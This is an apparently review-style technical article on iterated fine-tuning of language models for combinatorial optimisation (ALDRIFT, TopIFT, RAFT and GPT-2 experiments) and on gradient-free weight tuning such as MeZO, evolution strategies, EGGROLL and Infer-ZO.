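A polynomial number of samples can still be large. In the twenty-choice problem, with the number of wrong choices as the cost, D is 20, and a draw from the target at T = 5 is fully correct 87% of the time. ALDRIFT takes 100 rounds to reach that target. With m = 200, it scores about 8 million proposals per round, or 800 million in total, while plain sampling finds the correct output in about a million draws. ALDRIFT has the advantage only in larger problems, such as one with a hundred choices, where plain sampling takes about 10³⁰ draws.

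Coarse learnability also can't hold for every cost. Suppose a single output among 2ⁿ equally likely ones costs 0 and all the others cost 1. No method can reliably find that output with polynomially many scores. If coarse learnability held here, Theorem 1 would provide such a method, so the assumption must fail. It fails because the training samples in the early rounds almost certainly don't include the zero-cost output, so the learner has no basis for making that output more likely. Retraining, like the searches described earlier, needs a score that improves with partial progress.

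### Where coarse learnability is a theorem

Awasthi and colleagues prove that coarse learnability holds in four simple settings.

The first is a single Gaussian fitted to a mixture of several Gaussians with variance 1. The fit can't reproduce the separate peaks, but maximum likelihood makes it wide enough to cover them. For two equal peaks at −3 and 3, the best single Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 10. No point is more than 2.6 times rarer under this fit than under the mixture. Halfway between the peaks, the fit produces points 28 times too often, which makes the chain reject some proposals but does no other harm. In general, the bound on the coverage ratio is proportional to e^k for k peaks, so it is useful only when there are few peaks.

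In the second setting, the model and the target belong to the same one-parameter exponential family, such as the Poisson distributions, and the fit becomes accurate as well as wide. For a yes-or-no variable, the proof requires the probability to stay away from 0 and 1, which excludes the values that the cross-entropy method approaches when it succeeds, as in the ten-bit example.

The third is kernel density estimation, which places a bump on each sample and averages the bumps. Statisticians usually make the bumps narrower as the number of samples grows, but narrow bumps leave the edges of the distribution uncovered. Awasthi and colleagues instead make each bump as wide as the target, which in their proof is a single Gaussian. The coverage ratio is then at most 8·e^n in n dimensions, or about 176,000 for n = 10.

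The fourth is the most ambitious, because it covers a complete optimisation problem. The cost can have many local minima but must lie between two quadratic bowls with the same lowest point x*:

(μ/2)·‖x − x*‖² ≤ d(x) − d(x*) ≤ (H/2)·‖x − x*‖².

The base model and each fitted model are Gaussians. Each fitted model is centred on the average of the corrected samples, but its width comes from the lower bowl instead of from the samples. This keeps the fitted model wide enough to cover the target no matter how large τ becomes. A modified ALDRIFT multiplies τ by 1 + 1/n in each round and uses rejection sampling for the correction.

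The number of samples ALDRIFT needs to reach an expected cost within ε of the minimum grows only about as fast as log(1/ε). Each additional decimal place of precision adds a roughly constant number of samples, whereas in a ten-dimensional grid search it would multiply the number by up to ten billion. Methods that repeatedly divide the space into smaller cells achieve the same rate. ALDRIFT must be given the curvature of the bowls in advance, but some of these methods don't need it.

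The constants are enormous, however. The bound on the coverage ratio is

K = 2^(n/2) · B⁵ · e^(1+2n),

where B is at least 2^(n/2). In ten dimensions this is at least 1.4 · 10¹⁸. It is only an upper bound, so the algorithm may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that it is practical.

No one has proved coarse learnability for language models. Awasthi and colleagues call such a proof an ideal goal and ask which architectures and training methods would make the property hold. The Gaussian results suggest that a model too simple for its target spreads out. A large network trained on a few texts can do the opposite and memorise them.

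### A test in ten dimensions

Awasthi and colleagues compared ALDRIFT and TopIFT on a function with a bowl shape and many ripples:

d(x) = (μ/2)·‖x‖² + A · Σ (1 − cos(ω·xᵢ)).

The sum runs over ten coordinates, and the global minimum is at zero. In one setting (μ = 0.5, A = 2, ω = 3), the search started at 6 in each coordinate and had to cross several valleys, which are about 2.1 apart. In another (μ = 1, A = 0.5, ω = 4), it started at 1.35, almost exactly at the bottom of the valley next to the global minimum.

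Both methods used Gaussian models and the same number of samples. ALDRIFT produced 200 corrected samples per round, with chains of 50 steps, while τ rose from 0.1 to 20. TopIFT drew 10,000 samples per round, kept the best 200 and fitted the Gaussian's mean and covariance to them.

In results averaged over ten runs, TopIFT got trapped in a local minimum in both settings. Its elite samples came from a single valley, and the fitted model's variance then shrank almost to zero. ALDRIFT got close to the global minimum but stalled as its acceptance rate approached zero.

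ALDRIFT stalls because its fitted model is too wide. In the first setting, the ripples make the cost curve 37 times more sharply near zero than the bowl alone would. At τ = 20, the model is therefore more than eight times as wide as the target in each coordinate. Over ten coordinates, it samples points near the target's centre about two billion times too rarely, even if its mean is exactly right. A chain of 50 steps has almost no chance of landing there. Awasthi and colleagues suggest switching to an ordinary local method once ALDRIFT has found the right valley.

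The test shows that the loop can fail when the model narrows too quickly. It is weaker evidence for the correction step, because ALDRIFT, unlike TopIFT, both corrected its samples and used a wide model based on a known lower bound on the curvature. Testing TopIFT with the same wide model, or with ordinary smoothing, would show how much each change contributes. Awasthi and colleagues note that TopIFT becomes competitive with many samples.

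### Reward-ranked fine-tuning

In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) had already applied a similar loop to language models. They sample K answers to each prompt in a batch, fine-tune the model on the highest-reward answer to each prompt, and repeat until the reward stops rising. They report that this improved both the reward and other automatic measures for LLaMA-7B on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness.

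RAFT and TopIFT select samples in much the same way, but RAFT chooses the best answer to each prompt and trains one model for all prompts, while TopIFT chooses the best samples for a single problem and trains a separate copy of the model for it. Dong and colleagues describe RAFT as repeatedly learning from best-of-K. If the model learned perfectly, the effect would compound. The best of K samples from a model that already imitates best-of-K is equivalent to the best of K² from the base model, so three rounds with K = 8 would match best-of-512. Fine-tuning usually falls short of this because it only partly reproduces the selected distribution.

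Sampling and training are separate steps, so RAFT can load one model at a time, whereas PPO typically needs four in memory. Like TopIFT, its basic version uses only the order of the rewards and no output probabilities. An optional version limits how far the model moves from where it started by ranking answers by

R(s) − β · ln(π(s)/π₀(s)),

where π is the current model, π₀ the initial one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This version does need output probabilities. Unlike ALDRIFT's correction, the penalty only changes which answers RAFT selects, so it doesn't make the training samples follow a chosen target distribution.

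## What did the experiments with GPT-2 show?

Awasthi and colleagues tested TopIFT on two small tasks with GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. TopIFT repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its best-scoring samples. In both tasks, the model shifted strongly towards outputs with better scores. However, the best answer to the first task is one number repeated, and the best answer to the second involves counting from 0 to 15. Language models produce such patterns easily, so it is unclear how much GPT-2 learned from the scores.

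*Combinatorial Optimization via LLM-driven Iterated Fine-tuning* (2025), the first version of the paper, argues in its abstract that language models interpret local requirements well but have difficulty with global ones. The experiments therefore combine a model that has learned some local rules with a score that measures the global result.

### Scheduling visits to ten stations

In the first task, a schedule gives each of ten stations a visit time from 1 to 20 and is scored by its total waiting time, where lower is better. A visit time of t leaves a wait of 20 − t before the next station. There are nine waits between the ten stations, so the total ranges from 0 (for a schedule of all 20s) to 171.

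Awasthi and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 only on the time limits, which taught it to write valid schedules but not good ones. TopIFT then drew 48 schedules per round, kept the best four and fine-tuned the model on them. Eight rounds used 384 schedules in total. They repeated the experiment 20 times and compared it with two baselines:

| Method | Schedules scored | Total waiting |
|---|---|---|
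| Best-of-400 from the starting model | 400 | 100 or more |
| One round of retraining | Same budget as TopIFT | 81 |
| TopIFT, eight rounds | 384 | 0 in almost all runs |

The comparison is fair in the number of scores used, and repeated retraining clearly did better. The model also can't have just memorised its training texts, because it reached a cost of 81 after a single round of retraining. The best of 400 schedules from the starting model had a cost of at least 100, so the schedules used in that round almost certainly did too.

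The starting model seems to have done worse than random scheduling, according to calculations that are not from the paper. If every visit time were independent and uniformly random, each wait would average 9.5 and the total would average 85.5. The best of 400 random schedules would have a cost in the mid-30s. About four in five random schedules would have a cost below 100, so a single random schedule would usually beat the best of 400 from GPT-2.

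The baseline of 100 is therefore easy to beat, and the 81 from one round of retraining is only slightly better than an average random schedule. Fine-tuning on the time limits had apparently biased GPT-2 toward short visits. The later rounds had to overcome this bias, which makes the final result more impressive, but best-of-400 would have looked much better with a more neutral starting model.

The task is also easy for ordinary search. Each visit time affects the cost separately, so a program can try all 20 values at one station, keep the best and move on to the next. This takes at most 191 scores, about half as many as TopIFT used. The experiment shows something about how a language model responds to retraining, but not that retraining is a good way to solve scheduling problems.

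### Selection alone doesn't explain the result

Keeping the best twelfth of the samples makes any given schedule at most 12 times as likely. If each new model exactly reproduces the selected distribution, eight rounds therefore raise a schedule's probability by a factor of at most 12⁸, or about 430 million.

When schedules are drawn uniformly at random, the nine visit times that matter all equal 20 in about two of every trillion schedules. Multiplying that probability by 430 million gives less than one in a thousand. TopIFT found such a schedule in almost every run, so selection with perfect fitting can't explain its success from a uniform start.

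GPT-2 didn't start from a uniform distribution. Language models tend to repeat themselves, so it could have produced all 20s more often than a random process would, even if it was worse than random on average. For selection alone to explain the result, the starting probability of all 20s would have to be at least about one in 430 million. This would be simple to check, because GPT-2 assigns an exact probability to any text.

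Another possibility is that the model combined good parts of different schedules, as the cross-entropy method does in the ten-bit example. Suppose GPT-2 were replaced by a separate table of probabilities for each station, with every table initially uniform. Each of the best four of 48 schedules would have about a 12% chance of giving any particular station a visit time of 20. The chance that at least one of the four has a 20 there is about 40%, and the chance that this holds for all nine stations is roughly one in 3,600. Nearly every run would therefore lose the value 20 at some station in the first round and could never recover it. A language model doesn't set probabilities to exactly zero, but it is still unlikely to have succeeded so reliably by learning each station separately from four examples.

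GPT-2 must have carried something over from one station to another. It may have learned from the selected schedules that longer visits are better, and generalised by writing longer visits than it had seen. Or it may have collapsed into repeating one number.

Under the second explanation, the model has to learn very little. A model that always writes the same number ten times can write only 20 schedules, instead of about ten trillion. If it chose among these 20 at random, 48 draws would include the schedule of all 20s 91% of the time. TopIFT would then keep that schedule and fine-tune on it, and the next model would produce it more often.

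Retraining on very few texts makes such a collapse plausible. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) retrained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on its own text for 11 generations and reports in its title that surface markers become stronger while deep syntax disappears. Each generation used 3,000 texts, compared with four in the scheduling task. Sampling penalized repetition, so the experiment can't show how much the model would have repeated itself without the penalty. The result supports the idea that retraining amplifies superficial patterns, but it is only indirect evidence about schedules.

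In the earlier test on a rippled function in ten dimensions, TopIFT narrowed too quickly and got stuck in a local minimum. Narrowing quickly may have helped here, because the best repeated number happens to be the global optimum.

### An experiment that could tell the explanations apart

The simplest test is to change the task so that the best schedule doesn't repeat a number. For example, the ideal visit times at the nine stations that matter could be

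14, 4, 18, 8, 2, 16, 10, 6, 12,

with a cost equal to the total distance from these values. As before, a random schedule would be perfect about twice in a trillion draws. The starting model, number of samples and number of rounds could all stay the same.

The lowest cost a model can reach on this task by repeating one number is 40, which it gets by writing 10 everywhere. If TopIFT got close to zero, repetition couldn't explain the result. If it ended with nearly identical numbers and a cost of about 40, that would be strong evidence of collapse. Other failures would be harder to interpret, because learning a different value for each station from four examples is harder than learning to prefer long visits.

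A second control would run the original task but choose the four training schedules at random in each round. If the model still ended up repeating a single number, the repetition would come from retraining itself, and the scores in TopIFT would mainly determine which number is repeated. Publishing the schedules from each round would also help, because if the collapse explanation is right, schedules such as all 15s or all 18s should appear before the cost reaches zero.

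These tests would take little computing time. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It*, all 11 generations of GPT-2 took about eight hours on a single graphics processor, and each generation involved far more text than TopIFT needs.

### Finding spanning trees

The second task used graphs with 16 vertices. A spanning tree is a set of edges that connects all the vertices without forming a loop. The most restrictive kind is a Hamiltonian path, which runs through every vertex once, so no vertex has more than two neighbours along the path. Every graph contained at least one such path, because Awasthi and colleagues had planted one in it.

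TopIFT drew 200 outputs in each of three rounds, 600 in total, and again kept four. The final output was connected in all 15 instances but wasn't always a Hamiltonian path.

Fifteen successes out of 15 are encouraging but leave a lot of uncertainty. Even with a true failure rate of 18%, all 15 attempts would succeed 5% of the time.

Connectedness is also not very rare. If 15 edges are picked at random from the 120 possible pairs of 16 vertices, they form a spanning tree about 1.5% of the time, so 600 random draws would contain about nine. This calculation, also not in the paper, is only a rough guide because the actual graphs didn't include every pair and GPT-2 doesn't pick edges at random. But it suggests that finding a connected output in 600 attempts isn't strong evidence for retraining. Finding a Hamiltonian path would be strong evidence, since random edges form one only about once in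 450,000 draws, but TopIFT was less reliable at that task.

The planted path had the same weakness as the schedule of all 20s. In every graph it ran through the vertices in order from 0 to 15, and counting upwards is one of the most common patterns in text, so a model could write much of the path without learning anything about the graph. GPT-2 evidently didn't just count every time, since TopIFT sometimes failed to find a Hamiltonian path. Giving the vertices random labels would remove the problem, because the model would have to find the path from the edges and the scores.

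### What the experiments leave untested

Awasthi and colleagues describe the evidence as qualitative. They tested TopIFT rather than ALDRIFT, the algorithm with the correction step and the theoretical guarantee. They also didn't measure the density (coverage) ratios between the target and the fitted model, so the experiments don't verify coarse learnability, the assumption behind the guarantee.

The difference between the two algorithms is large even in the scheduling task. From a uniform start, about 63% of schedules drawn from the target distribution at T = 3 would have no waiting. ALDRIFT raises the tilt strength by 1/D per round, and D is 171 here, so it would need 513 rounds of fine-tuning to reach T = 3, while TopIFT used eight rounds in total. With only four corrected samples per round, ALDRIFT would draw about 35,000 schedules, and the theorem requires more samples than that.

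Soft selection, which Awasthi and colleagues use to explain why retraining leads to the target distribution, would also have changed the model much less than the experiment did. With M = 12, eight rounds of it would reach a tilt strength of only about 0.12. Starting from uniform schedules and with perfect fitting, those rounds would lower the average wait from 85.5 to about 53. TopIFT's hard cutoff selects much more strongly, and GPT-2's imperfect fitting apparently moved the model even further.

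Low cost can even be a sign of poor coverage. At a mild tilt, the target spreads over a huge number of schedules. A model that has collapsed onto all 20s has the lowest possible cost, but it produces nearly all of those schedules far too rarely. It has also lost any preferences the base model had among them, and keeping those preferences was the reason for using a language model.

A smaller version of the task would let researchers measure coverage directly. With three stations there are only 8,000 schedules, so a program could calculate the probability of each one under the starting model, the fitted model and the target. These probabilities would show in every round whether the fitted model still covered the target, although the result might not carry over to longer outputs.

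### Do language models still struggle with global requirements?

To support their claim about global requirements, Awasthi and colleagues asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 to find cycles in graphs. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so this test is now mainly of historical interest.

In more recent benchmarks, accuracy still falls as graphs grow. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) tested models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Most scored below 50% once the graphs had more than 120 nodes. Accuracy also fell when the graph stayed the same but its description became wordier, so part of the difficulty comes from the length of the text. The models often checked their own work, but most of this checking didn't help.

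*GTA* (2026) compared two smaller models, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini, with the reasoning model QwQ-32B. As the graphs grew, the smaller models' accuracy declined steadily on easy tasks and dropped sharply on hard ones. A system that adapts the description of the graph and breaks the problem into parts made Phi-4 more accurate on the hard tasks at every graph size tested, but Phi-4 still lost accuracy faster than QwQ-32B.

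These three models are well behind the best ones now available, so the results say little about what current models can do.

A model also doesn't have to work through a graph in text if it can write and run a program. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats these as separate abilities and tests both on 202 tasks, each with graphs of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 nodes. In the coding tests, the graph is either in a file or in the prompt. A standard program can check whether a graph is connected in a fraction of a second, even with 10,000 nodes.

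TopIFT is therefore most useful when nobody can write down the local preferences, as in the scenic-route example. The scheduling task doesn't test that situation, because its only local rule is that each number must lie between 1 and 20.

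## How can a model's weights be tuned without backpropagation?

TopIFT's retraining step normally still requires backpropagation. The alternative is to make small random changes to the weights, measure how the score changes, and move the weights in the directions that improved it.

### The two-point estimate

Let f(θ) be the cost of a model with weights θ, averaged over a batch of examples. Draw a random direction z, with one random number for each weight, and choose a small step size ε. Then run the model with weights θ + εz and again with θ − εz. The difference between the two costs, divided by 2ε, approximates the slope of f along z. Multiplying the slope by z gives an estimate of the whole gradient:

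ĝ = ((f(θ + εz) − f(θ − εz)) / 2ε) · z.

For example, the function f(x, y) = x² + 3y² has the gradient (2, 6) at the point (1, 1).

- In direction (1, 1), the two costs are 4(1 + ε)² and 4(1 − ε)². They differ by 16ε, so the slope is 8 and the estimate is (8, 8).
- In direction (1, −1), the costs differ by −8ε, so the slope is −4 and the estimate is (−4, 4).

Neither estimate is close to the gradient, and the second even has the wrong sign for x. But their average is exactly (2, 6).

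On average, the estimate equals the true gradient if the entries of the random direction z are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. If the true gradient is (g₁, g₂, …), the slope along z is z₁g₁ + z₂g₂ + …. The estimate is this slope times z, so its first entry is z₁²g₁ + z₁z₂g₂ + …. Because z₁² averages 1 and z₁z₂ averages 0, the first entry averages g₁. The same argument applies to the other entries.

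The step size cancelled out in the example because f is quadratic. Curvature raises f by the same amount on both sides, so it cancels in the difference. A one-sided estimate like TIDE's, which compares θ + εz with θ itself, would give a slope of 8 + 4ε in the first direction.

### Why more weights mean more noise

The squared lengths of the two estimates are 128 and 32, with an average of 80, while the gradient's squared length is 40. The excess is noise, and it grows with the number of weights. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, prove that for P weights and an average over N random directions, the estimate's mean squared length exceeds the gradient's by a factor of

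(P + N − 1) / N.

With two weights and one direction, the factor is 2, as in the example. With 7 billion weights and 30 directions, it is about 233 million. The learning rate has to be smaller by the same factor to avoid overshooting, and standard theory predicts that training slows down accordingly.

Parfenov, Evseev and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Order Optimization for LLM Fine-Tuning via Learnable Direction Sampling*, explain the problem geometrically. In a model with P weights, the squared cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient averages about 1/P. For 7 billion weights, a typical cosine is about 1 in 84,000, so nearly all of each random step is perpendicular to the gradient. They propose learning which directions to try by shifting the centre of the random distribution towards directions that worked before. This requires one extra vector as large as the model.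 Their proof removes the dependence on P, but it uses a derivative that the practical algorithm can only estimate.

### MeZO

Malladi and colleagues first used the two-point estimate to fine-tune all the weights of large language models, with a method called MeZO. A simple implementation would have to store z, which is as large as the model itself. MeZO stores only the seed of the random number generator and recreates z whenever it needs it:

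1. Choose a random seed and a batch of training examples.
2. Generate z from the seed, add εz to the weights and compute the cost.
3. Generate z again, subtract 2εz and compute the cost.
4. Generate z again and add εz, which restores the original weights.
5. Generate z a last time and subtract z times the slope times the learning rate.

Training therefore needs no more memory than running the model. For OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, backpropagation with the standard optimiser Adam used about 12 times as much memory. A single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory could train a 30-billion-parameter model using MeZO, but only a 2.7-billion-parameter model using Adam. Anyone with the original copy of a 66-billion-parameter model can also recreate the version trained for 20,000 steps from one seed and 20,000 slopes, which take up less than 0.1 megabytes.

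On OPT-13B, the best version of MeZO beat ordinary fine-tuning or came within 1% of it on 7 of 11 tasks. But it took 20,000 steps instead of 625, and on the smaller model RoBERTa-large it took 100,000 instead of 1,000. Each step takes less compute, and Malladi and colleagues report that MeZO needed only half as many processor-hours as Adam for a 30-billion-parameter model, though they warn that this comparison depends heavily on the implementation.

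Most of these experiments don't quite count as steering by scores alone. The cost was cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct answer, which requires known answers and access to the model's probabilities. It also responds to the smallest change in the weights, while accuracy changes only when an answer flips from wrong to right or back. Malladi and colleagues therefore also tried accuracy as the score on RoBERTa-large. The results, in percent, were:

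| Task | No training | MeZO with accuracy | MeZO with cross-entropy | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment, two classes) | 79.0 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 93.9 |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five classes) | 35.5 | 48.9 | 53.2 | 55.9 |
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 50.2 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 88.7 |
| TREC (question types) | 32.0 | 68.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |

Accuracy alone was enough for a large improvement on every task. On TREC, however, it left a gap of 26 points to cross-entropy.

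MeZO worked only when a prompt made the task resemble what the model had learned in pretraining. *Variance-reduced Zeroth-Order Methods for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Gautam, Park and colleagues, 2024) removed this requirement with a less noisy version of MeZO, which raised test accuracy by up to 20%. *FZOO* (2025) averages several one-sided gradient estimates and adjusts its step size to the spread of the losses. It needed a third as many forward passes as MeZO on average, and an eighteenth as many on RoBERTa-large.

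### Evolution strategies with 30 perturbations

In Qiu and colleagues' version of evolution strategies (ES), each iteration has five steps:

1. Draw N = 30 random seeds, one for each perturbation zᵢ.
2. Add εzᵢ to the weights, have the model answer a batch of questions and record the average reward Rᵢ.
3. Subtract the same noise again, and repeat step 2 with the next seed.
4. Standardise the rewards: aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
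5. Update the weights: θ ← θ + (α/N) · Σ aᵢzᵢ, where α is the learning rate.

Suppose there are only four perturbations, with rewards of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. Their standardised rewards are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the weights move towards the first perturbation and away from the last by the same amount. Subtracting the mean provides a baseline for comparison, as the second point does in the two-point estimate. In step 2 the model always picks its most likely token, so differences in reward come from the weights and not from random sampling.

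Qiu and colleagues note that earlier versions of ES used at least 10,000 perturbations per iteration, on models with at most a few million weights. They fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion weights with 30 perturbations per iteration, and these models did better on an arithmetic puzzle than the same models trained with PPO or GRPO.

Even 30 may be more than necessary. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) traced much of the trouble with small populations to the standardisation in step 4. Cho and Han used pairs of perturbations, +εz and −εz, and subtracted one reward from the other. With two pairs, standardising the differences always gives +1 and −1, so a tiny difference between the pairs moves the weights as far as a large one.

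They tested this with two pairs on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and TREC. With standardisation, accuracy fell towards zero in all six combinations of model and task. Without it, accuracy rose in five and held steady in the sixth, the smallest model on GSM8K.

Ties are another danger for small populations. If both models in a pair get the same number of answers right, the pair contains no information. Cho and Han estimate the probability of a tie as

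q ≈ 1 / √(4πB · c(1 − c)(1 − ρ)),

where B is the number of questions, c the model's accuracy and ρ the correlation between the two models' correct answers. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 16 questions, c is 0.47 and ρ is 0.42, which gives 19%. This matches the measured rate. Both pairs then tie in fewer than 4% of iterations, too few to explain the collapse. Larger batches make ties rarer, and cross-entropy practically rules them out.

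### Why doesn't the number of weights matter more?

Malladi and colleagues' explanation is that most of the noise is harmless. Adding random noise with variance v to every weight raises a quadratic loss, on average, by v/2 times the sum of its curvatures. In the example f(x, y) = x² + 3y², the curvatures are 2 and 6, so the average rise is 4v. If a model has billions of weights but the loss curves noticeably in only a hundred directions, noise in all the other directions barely raises the loss.

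The effective rank measures this as the sum of the curvatures divided by the largest one, which is 8/6 ≈ 1.3 in the example. Malladi and colleagues prove that if the effective rank is at most r near the current weights, the slowdown compared with ordinary gradient descent depends on r/N instead of P/N.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes" assumes a low effective rank and doesn't measure it, because that would have taken too much computation. As support, it cites measurements on other neural networks, where most curvatures were close to zero and a few were large. It also reports that MeZO converged about as fast when it tuned all the weights as when it tuned a small set of added parameters. If the number of weights determined the speed, tuning the small set should have been much faster.

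Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) found in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning only a small number of combinations of weights can work as well as fine-tuning all of them. This is further evidence for the general idea, but it doesn't establish a low effective rank, since good solutions could exist in a small subspace even if the loss curved strongly in many directions outside it.

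In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) found that when they ran ES or GRPO on GSM8K with fixed settings, the training reward often rose, peaked and then fell. They suggest that a few strongly curved directions produce the early gains, while noise slowly builds up along the many nearly flat ones. A toy model with 16 strongly and 112 weakly curved directions reproduces this pattern, and larger populations reduce the later decline. But they didn't measure the curvatures of real models either, and other mechanisms could produce the same rise and fall.

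They hypothesize that the number of important directions doesn't grow in proportion to model size. *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), a summary by Cognizant, where some of them work, goes further and describes larger models as having a lower effective dimension.

### Are better models common nearby?

Gan and Isola (2026) offer a different explanation in *Neural Thickets*. They added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and tested each perturbed model on several tasks. The larger the model, the more of its perturbed versions beat the original by a given margin. Most of these were specialists that improved on one task but got worse on others.

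Gan and Isola then applied best-of-N to the weights themselves. Their method, RandOpt, tries several thousand random perturbations, keeps the best 50 and chooses each answer by a vote among the resulting models. On models of up to 8 billion parameters, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES for the same amount of training computation. However, each answer takes 50 times as much computation, and the PPO and GRPO models in the main comparison gave only one answer per question. Some of the improvement came from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

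In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) show that ES can improve a model even when all the perturbed models are worse. So ES doesn't have to work by finding better models and moving towards them, although the results above suggest that it might. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with ES on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. At first, many of the perturbed models did better than the current one. Later in training, all 30 perturbed models did worse in nearly every iteration, but the current model kept improving.

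Their explanation is that all perturbed models lose a similar amount of reward to curvature. In billions of dimensions, random perturbations have almost the same length, so each moves almost equally far from the current weights. The differences between the models' rewards therefore still show which directions are better. Averaging 30 perturbations then cancels much of the noise, so the update is far shorter than a single perturbation and loses much less reward to curvature.

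With their settings (ε = 0.001, α = 0.0005 and N = 30), their formulas imply that the update loses 1/120 as much to curvature as a perturbed model does. Suppose the perturbed models score 6 points below the current one on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point. All 30 are then almost certainly worse than the current model. If the differences between them come entirely from the gradient, the update gains 0.5 points from moving in a better direction and loses 0.05 to curvature. If the gradient accounts for only a tenth of the variance, the gain is also 0.05, so the update doesn't improve the score.

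Two further experiments support this account. With a smaller ε of 0.0001 or 0.00025, some perturbed models did beat the current one, but training made much less progress. A tiny change in the weights can flip an answer, so the reward is jagged at very small scales, and this noise hides the difference between good and bad directions. In the second experiment, Dailey and colleagues moved the weights along only the best of the 30 perturbations, shortened to the length of a normal update. The model improved, but clearly less than with the weighted average.

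They also measured the gain per update for different population sizes. On Sudoku, the gain stopped growing at a population of about 30, presumably because curvature was by then reducing it only slightly. The update was still nearly all noise. For each unit the weights moved along the gradient, they moved about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions.

The two studies are compatible. Gan and Isola examined the weights around pretrained models. Dailey and colleagues also found many better models there at the start of training, but showed that ES can work without them. A low effective rank still matters, because the update's loss depends on the sum of the curvatures. If all 7 billion directions curved as strongly as the steepest one, averaging 30 perturbations would not be enough.

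### EGGROLL

Each perturbed model in ES needs its own copy of every weight matrix, at least temporarily. Generating and moving all these numbers takes much longer than the arithmetic, which makes large populations impractical. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) avoid this with a method called EGGROLL. For a weight matrix W with m rows and k columns, they draw two thin random matrices, A (m × r) and B (k × r), and use the perturbation

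E = (1/√r) · ABᵀ.

The rank r can be as low as 1. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a full perturbation has 16.8 million random numbers, and one of rank 1 needs only 8,192. The perturbed matrix never has to exist in memory, because

(W + εE)x = Wx + (ε/√r) · A(Bᵀx).

All perturbed models share the same W, and each adds a small correction of its own. For large populations and models with a billion parameters, this made training about a hundred times faster, reaching up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model. The final update averages many different perturbations, so it isn't limited to a low rank. With 30 perturbations of rank 1, its rank can be up to 30.

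Sarkar and colleagues report results competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. They also found that training a small language model from scratch requires large populations, and they used populations of up to 1,048,576. The contrast with fine-tuning fits the view that pretraining makes small populations sufficient.

Low-rank perturbations might point in the wrong direction on average (bias) or vary more from one draw to the next (variance). Kaya and Hashemi (2026) analyse both problems in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*. On a quadratic function, there is no bias at any rank or step size, for the same reason that ε cancelled in the earlier example. On other functions, the leading extra error is proportional to ε²/r.

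Kaya and Hashemi show that this bias can matter in principle. They construct a four-variable function made of cosines on which rank-1 updates move away from the maximum and rank-2 updates move towards it. Their example uses ε = 1, about a thousand times the value in the ES experiments. But ε applies to each weight separately, so even at ε = 0.001 a perturbation of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has a total length of about 4. It is therefore hard to tell from ε alone whether the bias is negligible for a language model.

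The variance is less of a concern. Relative to the squared length of the gradient, the variance of a single estimate is

mk + 1 + 2(m + k + 1)/r.

The last term is the extra noise from using a low rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, rank 1 adds 16,386 to a total of about 16.8 million, or 0.098%. The estimate from full-rank perturbations is already so noisy that a low rank hardly makes it worse.

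Kaya and Hashemi also reduced the computation needed. EGGROLL evaluates every perturbation twice, as +εE and −εE. Their version, LOO-ROLL, evaluates each perturbation once and compares its reward with the average of all the others, so the same amount of computation covers twice as many directions. For equal training time, LOO-ROLL was significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings and significantly worse in none. On GSM8K, the gains over EGGROLL were 2.9, 14.1 and 7.9 percentage points for models with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

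### Infer-ZO

A typical MeZO-style step rewrites all the weights four times: twice to perturb them, once to restore them and once to update them. *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Li and Ding, 2026) describes a system called Infer-ZO that avoids nearly all of this rewriting. It leaves the base weights in place and stores perturbations and past updates as thin matrices. Standard inference software can already apply such matrices, because many users fine-tune models with small low-rank additions called LoRA adapters.

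Li and Ding measured how much each change shortened a step on Qwen3-14B:

| Version, each including the changes above it | Time per step (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Full perturbations and updates | 911 |
| Low-rank perturbations | 516 |
| Fewer updates to the stored weights | 304 |
| Evaluations sent as ordinary inference requests | 205 |
| No computation on the padding between short and long texts | 98 |

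On the same model, a full Infer-ZO step took 92.99 milliseconds and inference alone took 91.93, an overhead of 1.16%. In a separate test of 15 models with 350 million to 32 billion parameters, the overhead ranged from 1.63% to 10.23%, and it stayed at or below about 5% for models with at least 6.7 billion parameters. Infer-ZO steps were 2.1 to 9.9 times as fast as those of LoZO, an earlier method that uses low-rank perturbations, and the models learned about equally well. After 20,000 steps on SST-2, OPT-1.3B reached 91.4% accuracy with Infer-ZO and 91.1% with LoZO.

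Because the base weights don't have to change, the same copy of the model can serve ordinary users during training. The training updates reduced user request throughput by about 1% compared with a similar background load without them.

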